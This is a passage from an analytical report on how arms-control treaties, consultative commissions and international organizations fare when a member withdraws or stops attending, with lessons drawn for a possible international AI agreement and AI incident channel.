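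The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never agreed on a penalty for leaving. Several governments proposed that a withdrawing state should have to return nuclear equipment it had received as a member or keep it under inspection, but review conferences could not reach consensus. North Korea now probably has three sites producing highly enriched uranium, according to the German government, and Russia openly sympathizes with North Korea's nuclear ambitions.

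Yet no other party left the NPT in the twenty years after North Korea's withdrawal in 2003. South Korea and Japan had the strongest reasons to leave, and both have the industry to build a bomb. But both also have American protection, so they were not defenceless without the treaty's assurance about North Korea. If either had left, it would have put that protection at risk and alarmed the other.

### Did the others still gain?

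The answer differs a good deal between the four agreements, and in the Iran deal it differs between the participants.

| Agreement | What the remaining parties still gained | What staying cost them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE | Data and inspections, mainly on six former Soviet states | Little at first, more after 2022 | It worked among the rest for sixteen years, then nearly all suspended it |
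| Open Skies | Practice, contacts and flights, mostly between allies | Very little | It continues on a small scale |
| Iran deal | The others kept limits on Iran; Iran lost most of its trade | Iran bore nearly all of it | Iran complied for a year, then broke the limits one by one |
| NPT | Promises from nearly every other country not to build a bomb | Little for most, more for North Korea's neighbours | It continues with almost all its members |

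Where the benefits came from mattered more than the size of the departing member. Open Skies lost the United States and Russia, the two countries for which it mattered most, and is still operating, while the Iran deal kept six of its seven states and broke down. Most NPT parties gain from the restraint of their neighbours and rivals. Brazil's promise not to build nuclear weapons, for example, is worth the same to Argentina whatever North Korea does. Iran's benefit depended on the United States, which could withdraw it even if every other member stayed in the deal.

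Averaging the gains of the remaining parties would also be misleading. In 2018 the Europeans, Russia and China were all better off with the Iran nuclear deal than without it, but the deal depended on Iran, which was not. The others would have had to compensate Iran for the American sanctions, and they could not.

The CFE Treaty is the hardest case to interpret, because Russia's exit and the war in Ukraine both bear on the allies' decision to suspend it. Russia's absence alone did not end the treaty, since the other members kept complying for sixteen years after Russia stopped in 2007. But most of them could keep to the ceilings without giving anything up, so their compliance is weak evidence of whether states will accept a limit that burdens them. When it seemed that the limits might become inconvenient, the NATO members agreed to suspend the treaty, and all had done so within a year.

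An AI treaty that lost the United States or China could probably keep the parts that resemble the CFE data exchange. The remaining governments could still send each other incident reports and test results, and would learn something from them without giving up much. A cap that held back their own developers would be much harder to keep. For most of them, the main benefit of the cap would have been restraint by the two countries with the strongest AI industries, which the others could not replace.

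## Why do some consultative bodies and hotlines resume after one side stops attending?

A consultative body can evidently fare much better or worse than the agreement it serves. The Iran deal's commission kept meeting as the deal collapsed, while the New START commission stopped meeting even though both governments still promised to respect the treaty's limits. Governments often stop attending such bodies over disputes that have little to do with the bodies' work, and they may return within months or never.

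### What the Soviet Union left in 1983, and what it kept attending

On 23 November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles because NATO had begun to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that at the last session the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, invited his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, to make an opening statement, and Kvitsinsky read out his closing remarks instead. In December the talks on long-range nuclear weapons and on conventional forces in Europe also broke up with no date for another round, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* (1984).

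The conventional talks resumed in March 1984, but the nuclear talks took longer. In May the Soviet Union still insisted that NATO remove the new missiles first. In June it proposed separate talks on weapons in space, and the two governments spent the summer arguing over whether those should cover nuclear weapons too. In November, shortly after Ronald Reagan's re-election, the two governments announced that talks would start again in January 1985, with NATO's missiles still in place. The new talks covered space and nuclear weapons together, so the Soviet Union could attend without formally returning to the talks it had left. The American diplomat Thomas Simons thought the Soviets had "taken a pasting" in world opinion for walking out (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Simons, 1986*, 1986).

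The Soviet Union does not seem to have left the Standing Consultative Commission, where it and the United States discussed compliance with the ABM Treaty and the SALT agreements. The commission's founding text, the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), required it to meet at least twice a year and whenever either side's commissioner asked for a session. Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, called it a "silent service" in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

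The commission's 16th session began in August 1979, as Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and its 31st took place in July 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting*. The commission therefore averaged slightly more than two sessions a year. That average makes a long break unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the delegates met on time in the winter of 1983–84.

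How much the sessions achieved is less clear. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan wrote of "extensive exchanges" in the commission about Soviet violations. Both accounts may be right, since the delegations could have exchanged complaints at length but settled few of them.

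The Washington–Moscow hotline also kept working. The two governments had set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, as a link for written messages. On 17 July 1984, with the nuclear talks still suspended, they initialled an agreement to modernize it so that it could carry maps and pictures, which didn't require either side to concede anything about missiles.

### The navies' annual reviews

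The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 was meant to stop American and Soviet warships and aircraft from harassing each other. The two navies reported incidents through the naval attachés in each capital and met once a year to review them, as the Federation of American Scientists explains.

The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 put the reviews at risk. In April 1980 the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days against one of its ships, the Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, senior American officers considered postponing the next review, due in Moscow on 12 May, by ninety days. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, persuaded them not to, arguing that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the incidents (Winkler,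 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

For several years, the Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish social programme. Soviet officers visiting in 1979 had toured New York and Newport, but those who came in 1981 saw the Smithsonian museums and a home-and-garden store in Virginia. The Soviet delegates were offended and pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

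In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The American admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet said the harassment stopped after the United States protested through the agreement. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that the Soviet delegates were very conciliatory at the 1984 review. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the United States Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

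The two navies did miss a scheduled review in 1985. That March, a Soviet sentry in East Germany had killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. The Pentagon announced that it would cut back the visit's social events because Moscow had neither apologized nor compensated his family, and the Soviets then called off the visit without giving a formal reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*. Both sides said they still thought the talks were important and would look for another date. It is unclear when they held the missed session, but the two navies were still holding reviews in 2012.

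The Soviets accepted reduced hospitality in 1980 but not in 1985, perhaps because the Pentagon had publicly tied the second cut to a demand for an apology. Two meetings are too few to tell.

### China's military and nuclear talks

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks with the United States: one between regional commanders, one between defence policy officials, and one on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. Some contact continued, and the two countries' defence ministers met in Cambodia that November.

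The talks resumed only after President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore them at their meeting in California in November 2023. The two countries' most senior officers spoke that December, defence policy officials met in January 2024, and the maritime talks followed in April, but the regional commanders did not speak until September.

China and the United States also held a round of nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, the first in five years according to VOA, but there was no second round. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it would hold off on further consultations because American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the "political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) describes this as confirmation that China had rejected an American offer of more talks.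 The ministry added that China was still ready to communicate on arms control on the basis of "mutual respect" (Asia News Network, *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US*, 2024).

China cited Taiwan in both 2022 and 2024, but gave up different talks each time. In 2024 it kept the military talks, which Xi had personally agreed to restore eight months earlier, and dropped the nuclear ones. The nuclear talks were probably easier to give up. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and has long treated secrecy about them as protection, so it had less to gain from discussing them. The nuclear talks are not known to have resumed, although the nuclear dialogue that China, the United States and Russia announced in November 2026 may replace them. The military channels are in better condition. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to speed up work on military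 crisis communications and the AI incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### The NATO-Russia Council

Russia left its joint council with NATO during the alliance's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 and rejoined after the campaign ended, according to an opinion article in Chronicle.lu. In 2002, NATO and Russia replaced that council with a new one, created to consult on a wide range of security questions.

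In August 2008 NATO suspended meetings of the NATO-Russia Council because of Russia's war with Georgia. Russia continued to let supplies for NATO's forces in Afghanistan cross its territory. In March 2009 NATO's foreign ministers decided to resume formal meetings, although Russia still recognized the independence of the two Georgian regions it had occupied. A new American president wanted better relations with Moscow and needed help with Afghanistan. The ministers met their Russian colleague in Corfu that June.

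The second break, which followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, was much more serious. NATO suspended all practical cooperation, and although it said it would keep the council open for talks between ambassadors, the council did not meet for nearly two years. Euronews (2016) reported that when the ambassadors met in April 2016, they talked for a little over ninety minutes and NATO still ruled out practical cooperation. The council met ten times from 2016 to 2019, with Ukraine first on the agenda, according to NATO (2024).

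By the end of 2021, the NATO-Russia Council had not met for more than two years, and NATO and Russia had largely closed their missions to each other. The council met once more on 12 January 2022, when NATO rejected Russia's demand for a new security settlement in Europe, as The Moscow Times' *NATO-Russia Council* (2022) reported. NATO offered further meetings on arms control and military exercises, according to a NATO fact sheet (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the January meeting, and the council has not met since.

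The NATO-Russia Council may no longer exist. In December 2025 Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that NATO's secretary general had told ministers it had ceased to exist, according to TASS's *NATO has decided to disband NATO-Russia Council, says Sikorski*. UNN's *NATO-Russia Council officially ceased to exist* also relied on Sikorski, and it is unclear whether NATO adopted a formal decision. TASS reported that Russia's foreign ministry had already said it was senseless to comment on the plan. Whether the council still legally exists matters little for now, because neither side seems likely to propose a meeting soon.

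### Panmunjom and the Korean telephone lines

The 1953 Korean War armistice set up a Military Armistice Commission to deal with violations. It had ten officers, five from the American-led United Nations Command and five from North Korea and China, and either side could call a meeting, according to the United Nations (1994). In 1991 the Command appointed a South Korean general to lead its team, a post that Americans had always held. North Korea objected, and the commission has not held a full meeting since.

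North Korea withdrew from the commission altogether on 28 April 1994. It wanted a peace agreement with the United States alone, and it opened a "military liaison office" at Panmunjom, the border village where the commission met, to deal with the Americans directly. The Nautilus Institute's *North Korea’s Campaign Against the Korean Armistice* describes this as part of a campaign to force bilateral talks. Another United Nations (1994) document shows that the Command refused to let North Korea dismantle the commission but welcomed its assurance that it would keep the ceasefire. China withdrew its officers later that year.

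In 1998 North Korea and the UN Command agreed to hold talks between generals on armistice matters as a substitute for the old commission. The Nautilus Institute's *UNC Subsequent Agreements* (2018) lists the procedures. North Korea could talk to an American general without accepting the commission, and the Command could still treat the talks as part of the armistice. The generals met irregularly, with a gap from 2009 to 2018. In October 2018 the two Koreas and the Command also formed a three-way body to oversee disarmament at Panmunjom, according to the *2018 Defense White Paper* of South Korea's Ministry of National Defense.

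North Korea has cut and restored its telephone lines to the South many times. In March 2013 it cut a Red Cross line and then a military one, which it said was no longer necessary, according to NK News' *North Korea Cuts Another Inter-Korean Hotline*. It restored the military line that September. In June 2020 it cut the lines again over leaflets that activists were sending across the border. It restored them on 27 July 2021, cut them two weeks later as the United States and South Korea began military exercises, and restored them on 4 October, as Janes reported. In April 2023 it stopped answering. It is unclear whether the lines have worked since.

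### Testing the explanations

The table sets the cases side by side. "Continued" means contact or cooperation that went on during the break.

| Body or channel | Who stopped it, and when | Reason | What continued | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | Nobody, as far as is known | None | Sessions about twice a year | Still met in 1997 |
| Incidents at Sea reviews | Soviet Union, 1985 | Dispute over an officer's killing | Reports through attachés | Later resumed |
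| US-Soviet nuclear talks | Soviet Union, late 1983 | New missiles in Europe | The commission, naval reviews and hotline | New combined talks in 1985 |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Nobody | None | Routine tests | Modernized in 1984 |
| US-China military talks | China, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Some ministerial contact | Restored from December 2023 |
| NATO-Russia Council, first break | NATO, August 2008 | War in Georgia | Transit to Afghanistan | Resumed in 2009 |
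| NATO-Russia Council, second break | NATO, April 2014 | Annexation of Crimea | Ambassadors' meetings from 2016 | None since January 2022 |
| Korean armistice commission | North Korea, from 1991 | Wanted to deal with the US alone | The ceasefire and some contacts | Talks between generals from 1998 |
| Inter-Korean telephone lines | North Korea, repeatedly | Various | Contact through the UN Command at times | Restored several times; unanswered from April 2023 |
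| US-China nuclear talks | China, July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Military talks | Not known to have resumed |

A narrow technical remit, a common explanation for why channels survive, seems to help only if both sides want the problem solved. The Incidents at Sea reviews fit this explanation well, since the American and Soviet navies could discuss collisions without discussing Afghanistan. The Soviet Navy also needed the rules, because it sailed close to American ships all over the world. The US-China maritime talks had almost the same subject, but China cancelled them in 2022. Chinese officials have often said that the way to avoid incidents is for American ships and aircraft to stay away from China's coast. If they mean it, rules that make American patrols safer are partly a concession to the United States.

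Military staffing explains even less. Generals led both delegations to the Standing Consultative Commission in 1986, but the Korean armistice commission consisted entirely of officers, and the talks China cancelled in 2022 were also military. Meanwhile, the diplomats negotiating on conventional forces in Europe resumed work after three months. It may have helped the naval reviews that the Soviet Navy gained prestige from them and so had its own reason to defend them in Moscow.

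*Low publicity* probably helps. Nobody outside the Standing Consultative Commission expected an announcement after each session, so neither government had to explain to voters or allies why it was still talking to the other. The hotline fits this explanation less well because it is among the most famous channels in the world and has never stopped, though the public rarely sees its messages. Quiet bodies may instead last because their work is less controversial, which would also explain why they get little publicity.

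A *legal basis of its own* can help protect a body. In 1980 the American officers wanted to postpone the naval review, but a lawyer changed the decision by pointing to the agreement. Few cases show so clearly why a government attended. But North Korea left a commission that was based on the armistice, and China's maritime talks also had their own agreement. The NATO-Russia Council was based only on a political declaration and still resumed in 2009. A legal basis seems to strengthen officials who already want to keep talking, but it does not stop a leader who has decided to leave. It can also tie a body to a treaty that ends. The Standing Consultative Commission reached its 55th session in August 1997, with Russia and three other former Soviet states taking the Soviet seat, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997), but it lost its main purpose when the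 United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

If a body has a *fixed calendar*, somebody has to cancel the next meeting to stop it, whereas without one somebody has to propose each meeting. The US-China nuclear talks had no known calendar, so China could stop them just by not agreeing to another round. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, required a review every five years. The 1982 review began the day before the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev died, and the delegates kept working until 15 December, as the Standing Consultative Commission (1982) announced. But the New START commission also had a fixed calendar, and Russia still stopped attending. Most bodies with a calendar also had a legal basis, so these cases cannot show which of the two mattered more.

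The last explanation is that governments stop attending because it is a low-risk way to show displeasure, which accounts for why many channels both stop and resume. A government that cuts a telephone line shows anger without firing at anyone, and it can restore the line the next day. North Korea's cut telephone lines and China's cancelled talks in 2022 fit this description. In such cases the channel may resume once the government thinks it has made its point or wants something from the other side.

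Signalling does not explain what happened to the armistice commission, because North Korea wanted a different negotiating partner and had no interest in returning to the old one. Arranging a substitute took four years. Signalling also does not explain the NATO-Russia Council after 2022, when a large war had removed most of what the two sides might have discussed. The Soviet Union never cut the hotline as a signal, probably because doing so would have suggested that war was coming.

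In 1980 the Americans chose a less disruptive way to signal disapproval by turning down the banquets but keeping the meeting. A government that can send a junior delegation or cancel a dinner has less need to cancel the talks. The Soviet cancellation of 1985 shows that this approach can still fail.

None of the proposed features comes close to guaranteeing that a channel resumes. The two Soviet-American bodies that did best had nearly all of these features and dealt with dangers that both governments took seriously. When talks resumed after a long break, political leaders had usually decided to improve relations, as in 1984, 2009 and 2023. Officials could then restart the talks more quickly if they had a meeting place and people who knew the work.

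### When nobody answers

A government may refuse to use a channel in a crisis even if the channel formally exists and holds regular meetings. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. China refused, although the two ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. The Chinese defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

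In 1983 the Soviet Union refused an American request for a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, although the commission's founding memorandum required one "as soon as possible" after such a request. The United States had asked for the session because American intelligence had found a huge radar under construction at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States judged to violate the ABM Treaty. The refusal did limited harm, because a radar takes years to build and the commission was due to hold its ordinary sessions anyway. The Soviet government admitted only in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

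In 1986, the Soviets asked for a special session over Reagan's plan to abandon the SALT II limits. The Pentagon wanted to turn them down because of the Soviet refusal in 1983. Under pressure from Congress and NATO allies, Reagan overruled the Pentagon, and the session went ahead in July.

The objection is therefore fairly strong for emergencies, but weaker for routine work. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that his officers raised patterns of Soviet harassment at the next annual review "and those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints, and neither improvement depended on anyone answering an urgent phone call.

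Some channels have also worked in an emergency. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, the Soviets might have thought the United States was joining the war.

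Regular tests help show whether a line still works. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline exchange test messages every hour. The two Koreas agreed in October 2021 to speak at nine in the morning and five in the afternoon, so South Korea would know within a day if the North had stopped answering. But a routine call only shows that an operator is at the desk. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who were allowed to discuss it. An AI incident channel would have the same weakness if the official on duty had to wait for permission from a party leader or cabinet secretary while a still-running system did more damage.

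## How often do international organizations die after members leave?

The treaties and commissions described so far are well known partly because something dramatic happened to them. For a less selective picture, political scientists have listed the formal international organizations founded since 1815, recorded which members left and which organizations ended, and looked for a connection between the two. Exits are uncommon in these lists, about half the states that leave come back, and the average exit has no clear effect on an organization's survival. But the lists include only treaty-based organizations with permanent staff, so they exclude the AI dialogues and networks of recent years.

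### How many have died, and which

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within two decades.

Cooperation often continued in another form. Of the 218 organizations that died, 61 were replaced by a successor, as the League of Nations was by the United Nations, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing organization. Members dissolved 58, and 48 became inactive. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired. If organizations that were replaced or absorbed count as survivors, the share that died falls from 39 per cent to about 21.

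Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used survival analysis, which estimates how a trait changes an organization's risk of dying at a given age, provided it has survived to that age. European regional organizations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. Technical and scientific organizations survived comparatively well, while security organizations were more likely than economic ones to end without a successor. Deaths also clustered around upheavals. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organizations died, as did 18 per cent in the 1990s, but only 5 per cent died in the 1980s.

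Organizations with many members survived better too, but this is harder to interpret. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted members at the end of each organization's life, when a failing one may already have lost some. She also warns that successful organizations may attract more members.

A new body to enforce limits on frontier AI would be young, probably small, and concerned with security, all traits that raise the risk of an organization dying. A network that agrees on how to measure AI systems is closer to the Universal Postal Union, which has survived since 1874. But the postal union's work had little effect on the balance of power, and AI testing may come to affect it more.

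Some organizations that count as alive do very little. Julia Gray's 2018 study, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes it, separates working organizations from dead ones and from "zombies", which still exist in name but do little. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities only in 2012. Gray's measures cover 67 regional economic organizations, so nobody has a comparable count of zombies among other international organizations.

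### Does an exit make death more likely?

States seldom leave international organizations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 488 exits from 534 organizations between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide. The other 101 were suspensions in which the other members temporarily removed a state, often after a coup. Russia's suspension of New START was different because Russia suspended its own participation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also reported on the political science site Good Authority that withdrawals had not increased over the past 10 to 15 years and had affected only 17 per cent of organizations.

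The main test of whether exits cause organizations to die comes from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* They studied 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. Unlike Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, they did not count replaced or absorbed organizations as dead. For each organization and year, they recorded whether a member had announced its withdrawal the year before. They used the announcement because other members start to react then, usually a year or two before the exit takes effect. Their models control for each organization's region, purpose, size and membership rules, and the two world wars. Missing data reduced the main sample to 485 organizations.

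The table shows the published coefficients converted into risk ratios. A ratio of 2 means twice the risk of death in a given year, and the last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Exit announced in the previous year | Risk of death, relative to no such exit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.3 |
| Each additional member leaving | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
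| An economically powerful member | Practically zero | Not meaningful |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas take the first two results as support for their view that exits do not generally make an organization's death more likely. But the range for any exit runs from a 60 per cent reduction in risk to a sixfold increase, so it is safer to say that the data cannot show an effect either way. The range is wide because only about ten of the organizations that died, or 7 per cent, had ever lost a member through withdrawal.

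The result for founding members is statistically significant, but it disappears when the researchers date exits by the year they took effect. They suggest that a departing founder takes legitimacy and institutional memory with it, but accept that the exit may be a symptom of the organization's decline. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, stayed out when its treaty came up for renewal in 1982, and the council died in 1990. New technology and overproduction had pushed down the price of tin, and the council probably could not have kept it up even if both countries had stayed.

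The result for powerful members is not strong evidence that their exits help organizations survive. A model usually produces a figure that extreme when there are no deaths in the group, which here would mean that no organization died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. The model then cannot estimate whether the exit helped, or by how much.

Five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member eventually died, about 10 per cent, compared with roughly a quarter of all organizations. This comparison may understate the danger of losing a powerful member, because an organization that dies young has few years in which to lose one. "Powerful" members include any state in the top fifth by economic output or among the organization's three largest economies, so a medium-sized country can qualify in a small organization.

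One year is also a short delay compared with the researchers' own examples. In 1991 Australia, which mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite (the ore used to make aluminium), announced that it was leaving the International Bauxite Association. The association died in 1997, after losing other important members and running short of money. The researchers also tested longer-term and cumulative effects and found mostly similar results.

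They also say that none of the twelve organizations the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died, yet they describe the Tin Council dying after the United States left. The underlying data lack the council's last years, which may explain the discrepancy.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give several reasons why an organization might survive a powerful member's exit. The shock may push the remaining members into reforms they had been putting off. The exit may also end quarrels that took up their time, such as when some African countries boycotted meetings of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and tried to deny apartheid South Africa a vote there. Or the departing state may come back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found a lower risk of death where the state later returned, and a higher risk, of borderline statistical significance, where it did not. Part of this pattern is automatic,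 because a state can only rejoin an organization that still exists.

The most worrying exit from an AI organization would be by the United States or China, either of which would probably be both a founder and a powerful member. The study's results for founders and for powerful members point in opposite directions and come from separate models, so it includes no estimate for a state that is both.

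### Large secretariats

The size of an organization's staff may matter more to its survival than which members leave. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) covers 150 organizations. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had joined another organization. Those with more than 50 permanent staff had a risk of death three-quarters to nine-tenths lower than the others, depending on the period studied. Wars between members, falling national incomes, competition from other organizations and withdrawal clauses had no significant effect.

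An organization's staff can find compromises between members, look for new tasks and raise money elsewhere. In 2011, the United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, and its officials led the response to the budget crisis.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, since governments hire more people for organizations they value. The coding could exaggerate the result too. Exact staff numbers were missing mostly for organizations that had failed, and Debre and Dijkstra coded an organization as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff. An obscure organization that died decades ago is likely to have left few such signs. However, they checked older yearbooks and found that most organizations stayed either above or below 50 staff throughout their lives.

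Only four large organizations in the sample died. Three, including the League of Nations, ended after huge political shocks. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, worked on the subject closest to AI. Debre and Dijkstra attribute its end to a fast-changing policy area and competition from UNESCO, so a decent-sized staff does not always help an organization keep up with computing. The bureau was also one of the five organizations that died after losing a powerful member.

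### Coming back

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reported in 2024 that the departing state had rejoined in 40 per cent of cases. Their 2026 brief gives a figure of about half. According to Good Authority, almost 80 per cent of forcibly suspended states also return. None of these figures measures how quickly states returned.

The United States rejoined six of the twelve organizations it left between 1919 and 2011. By the dates in the 2024 article, those six absences lasted from five to 52 years, with a median of 14. Such an absence by a leading developer would be too long for an AI agreement, because the systems it covered would have changed radically by then.

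The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO twice. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas date the first exit to 1983, under Ronald Reagan, and the return to 2003, under George W. Bush. By then UNESCO had cut its budget and reformed its hiring, and Bush wanted international support for the war in Iraq. The United States left again in 2018, citing bias against Israel, and came back in 2023, partly to stop China from gaining influence over global standards in its absence. In 2025 it announced a third exit, due to take effect on 31 December 2026. UNESCO has survived, but it can hardly plan on American money or expertise for more than a few years at a time.

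The United States returned to the Paris climate agreement much faster. It left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. It could return quickly because a new president did not need a Senate vote to rejoin and only had to wait thirty days. The United States left again in January 2026. Easy re-entry did not make American participation stable, because a later president could also leave by signature. Even so, an AI agreement might be able to survive an absence of under four months if the absent state did not use the time to train a system the agreement was meant to prevent.

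### How the remaining members react

One exit does not usually lead to others. But when a powerful state leaves, others are more likely to follow, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Both happened at the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). When the United States left in 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and reorganized, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries, including Denmark, had left by 2017. They may have been following Britain, or they may all have had the same complaints.

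UNIDO counts as a survivor in all these statistics because it still exists, but governments that relied on its programmes over the past thirty years might not consider it one.

Remaining members may also become less willing to make new agreements with the state that left. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examined multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 and found 74,255 ratifications and 572 cases in which one state left while others remained bound, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. To measure the reaction, Schmidt took the first such exit from each of 222 treaties and compared how often members and non-members ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left.

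In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it, while non-members did not react similarly. Schmidt argues that members take an exit personally because the state has broken a commitment it made to them. When the United States first announced that it was leaving the Paris agreement, the chair of the group of least developed countries called it a "betrayal", and other governments publicly reaffirmed their commitments. Exits that attracted more attention had larger effects. After an exit from a security or economic treaty, members also ratified fewer agreements with the state on other subjects.

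Leaving a treaty does reduce the number of treaties a state can later make, but only slightly. A government that expected a decisive military or economic advantage from unrestricted AI development would probably accept that. Schmidt's results do not show whether the remaining members kept to the treaty after the state left.

### The sixty-six bodies

The largest current test began on 7 January 2026, when President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. Only six meet the researchers' definition of a formal intergovernmental organization, according to Good Authority, but the United States had never before left more than two in one year.

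The United States' list of organizations to leave includes those for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. The country is staying in the UN itself, NATO and the World Bank, where it has far more influence. Some bodies on the list have no member states, so the United States cannot leave them. They include the United Nations University, which published the 2026 brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas.

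The two researchers expect that the United States may reverse some of these withdrawals before they take effect, and that a later administration may rejoin other bodies. They also see an opportunity for the remaining members. The United States had begun to leave the World Health Organization before the organization's members agreed on a pandemic treaty, and the researchers think American negotiators might have prevented such an ambitious agreement. This is plausible but can't be tested.

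The American departures will be a slow and weak test of whether organizations die after a member leaves. In the 2024 data, about 0.7 per cent of organizations died in a typical year. At that rate, one would expect fewer than one death among the six organizations in a decade if the American exits had no effect. The survival of all six to 2036 would therefore be only mild evidence that losing the United States did them no harm.

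### What the counts leave out

To appear in these datasets, an organization must have at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. This excludes all bodies with only the United States and China as members, as well as the New START commission. The AI summits and the network of AI institutes have no founding treaty or permanent headquarters, so they would not qualify either.

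The UN's AI panel would be missing too, because the datasets omit bodies created by other organizations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites an earlier study that found that, between 1981 and 1992, such bodies died at a significantly higher rate than organizations founded directly by states.

An organization with three members dies by definition when one leaves, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas removed two such cases from their main analysis. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that collapsed in 1979 when Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left and only Britain remained. Their choice makes sense for a study of organizations in general. But only a handful of states can build frontier AI, and an agreement among three or four of them would be the kind of case the main analysis leaves out.

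The usual definition of death also delays when deaths are recorded, because an organization that keeps its members and secretariat counts as alive until it has gone ten years without a plenary meeting. If the same rule applied to the NATO-Russia Council, which last met in January 2022, the council could count as alive until 2032. An AI body could be inactive through several generations of models before it was recorded as dead.

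These statistics also measure only whether an institution survived, and by a rather generous standard. They do not measure whether members kept their promises to each other or whether a member stayed but stopped cooperating. The United States, for example, stopped paying UNESCO seven years before it formally left in 2018.

Finally, states choose which organizations to leave and when. They may leave one that is already failing, which makes exits look more damaging than they are, or one that matters little to them and can manage without them, which makes exits look harmless. States also carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, but it stayed after winning lower postal costs. The organizations that lose members are therefore the ones where bargaining failed, and their later troubles may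 come from the dispute as much as from the member's absence.

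## When does one party's defection lead the others to give up?

The other members kept the CFE treaty going for sixteen years after Russia stopped taking part, but Iran began to abandon its nuclear limits a year after the United States left the deal that set them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps to explain the difference. The remaining parties give up when they no longer benefit from restraint. Between two governments, whether they still benefit depends largely on how quickly each can detect a breach and how it responds. In a larger group, it also depends on how much of the agreement's benefit came from the party that defected.

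### Two parties and slow detection

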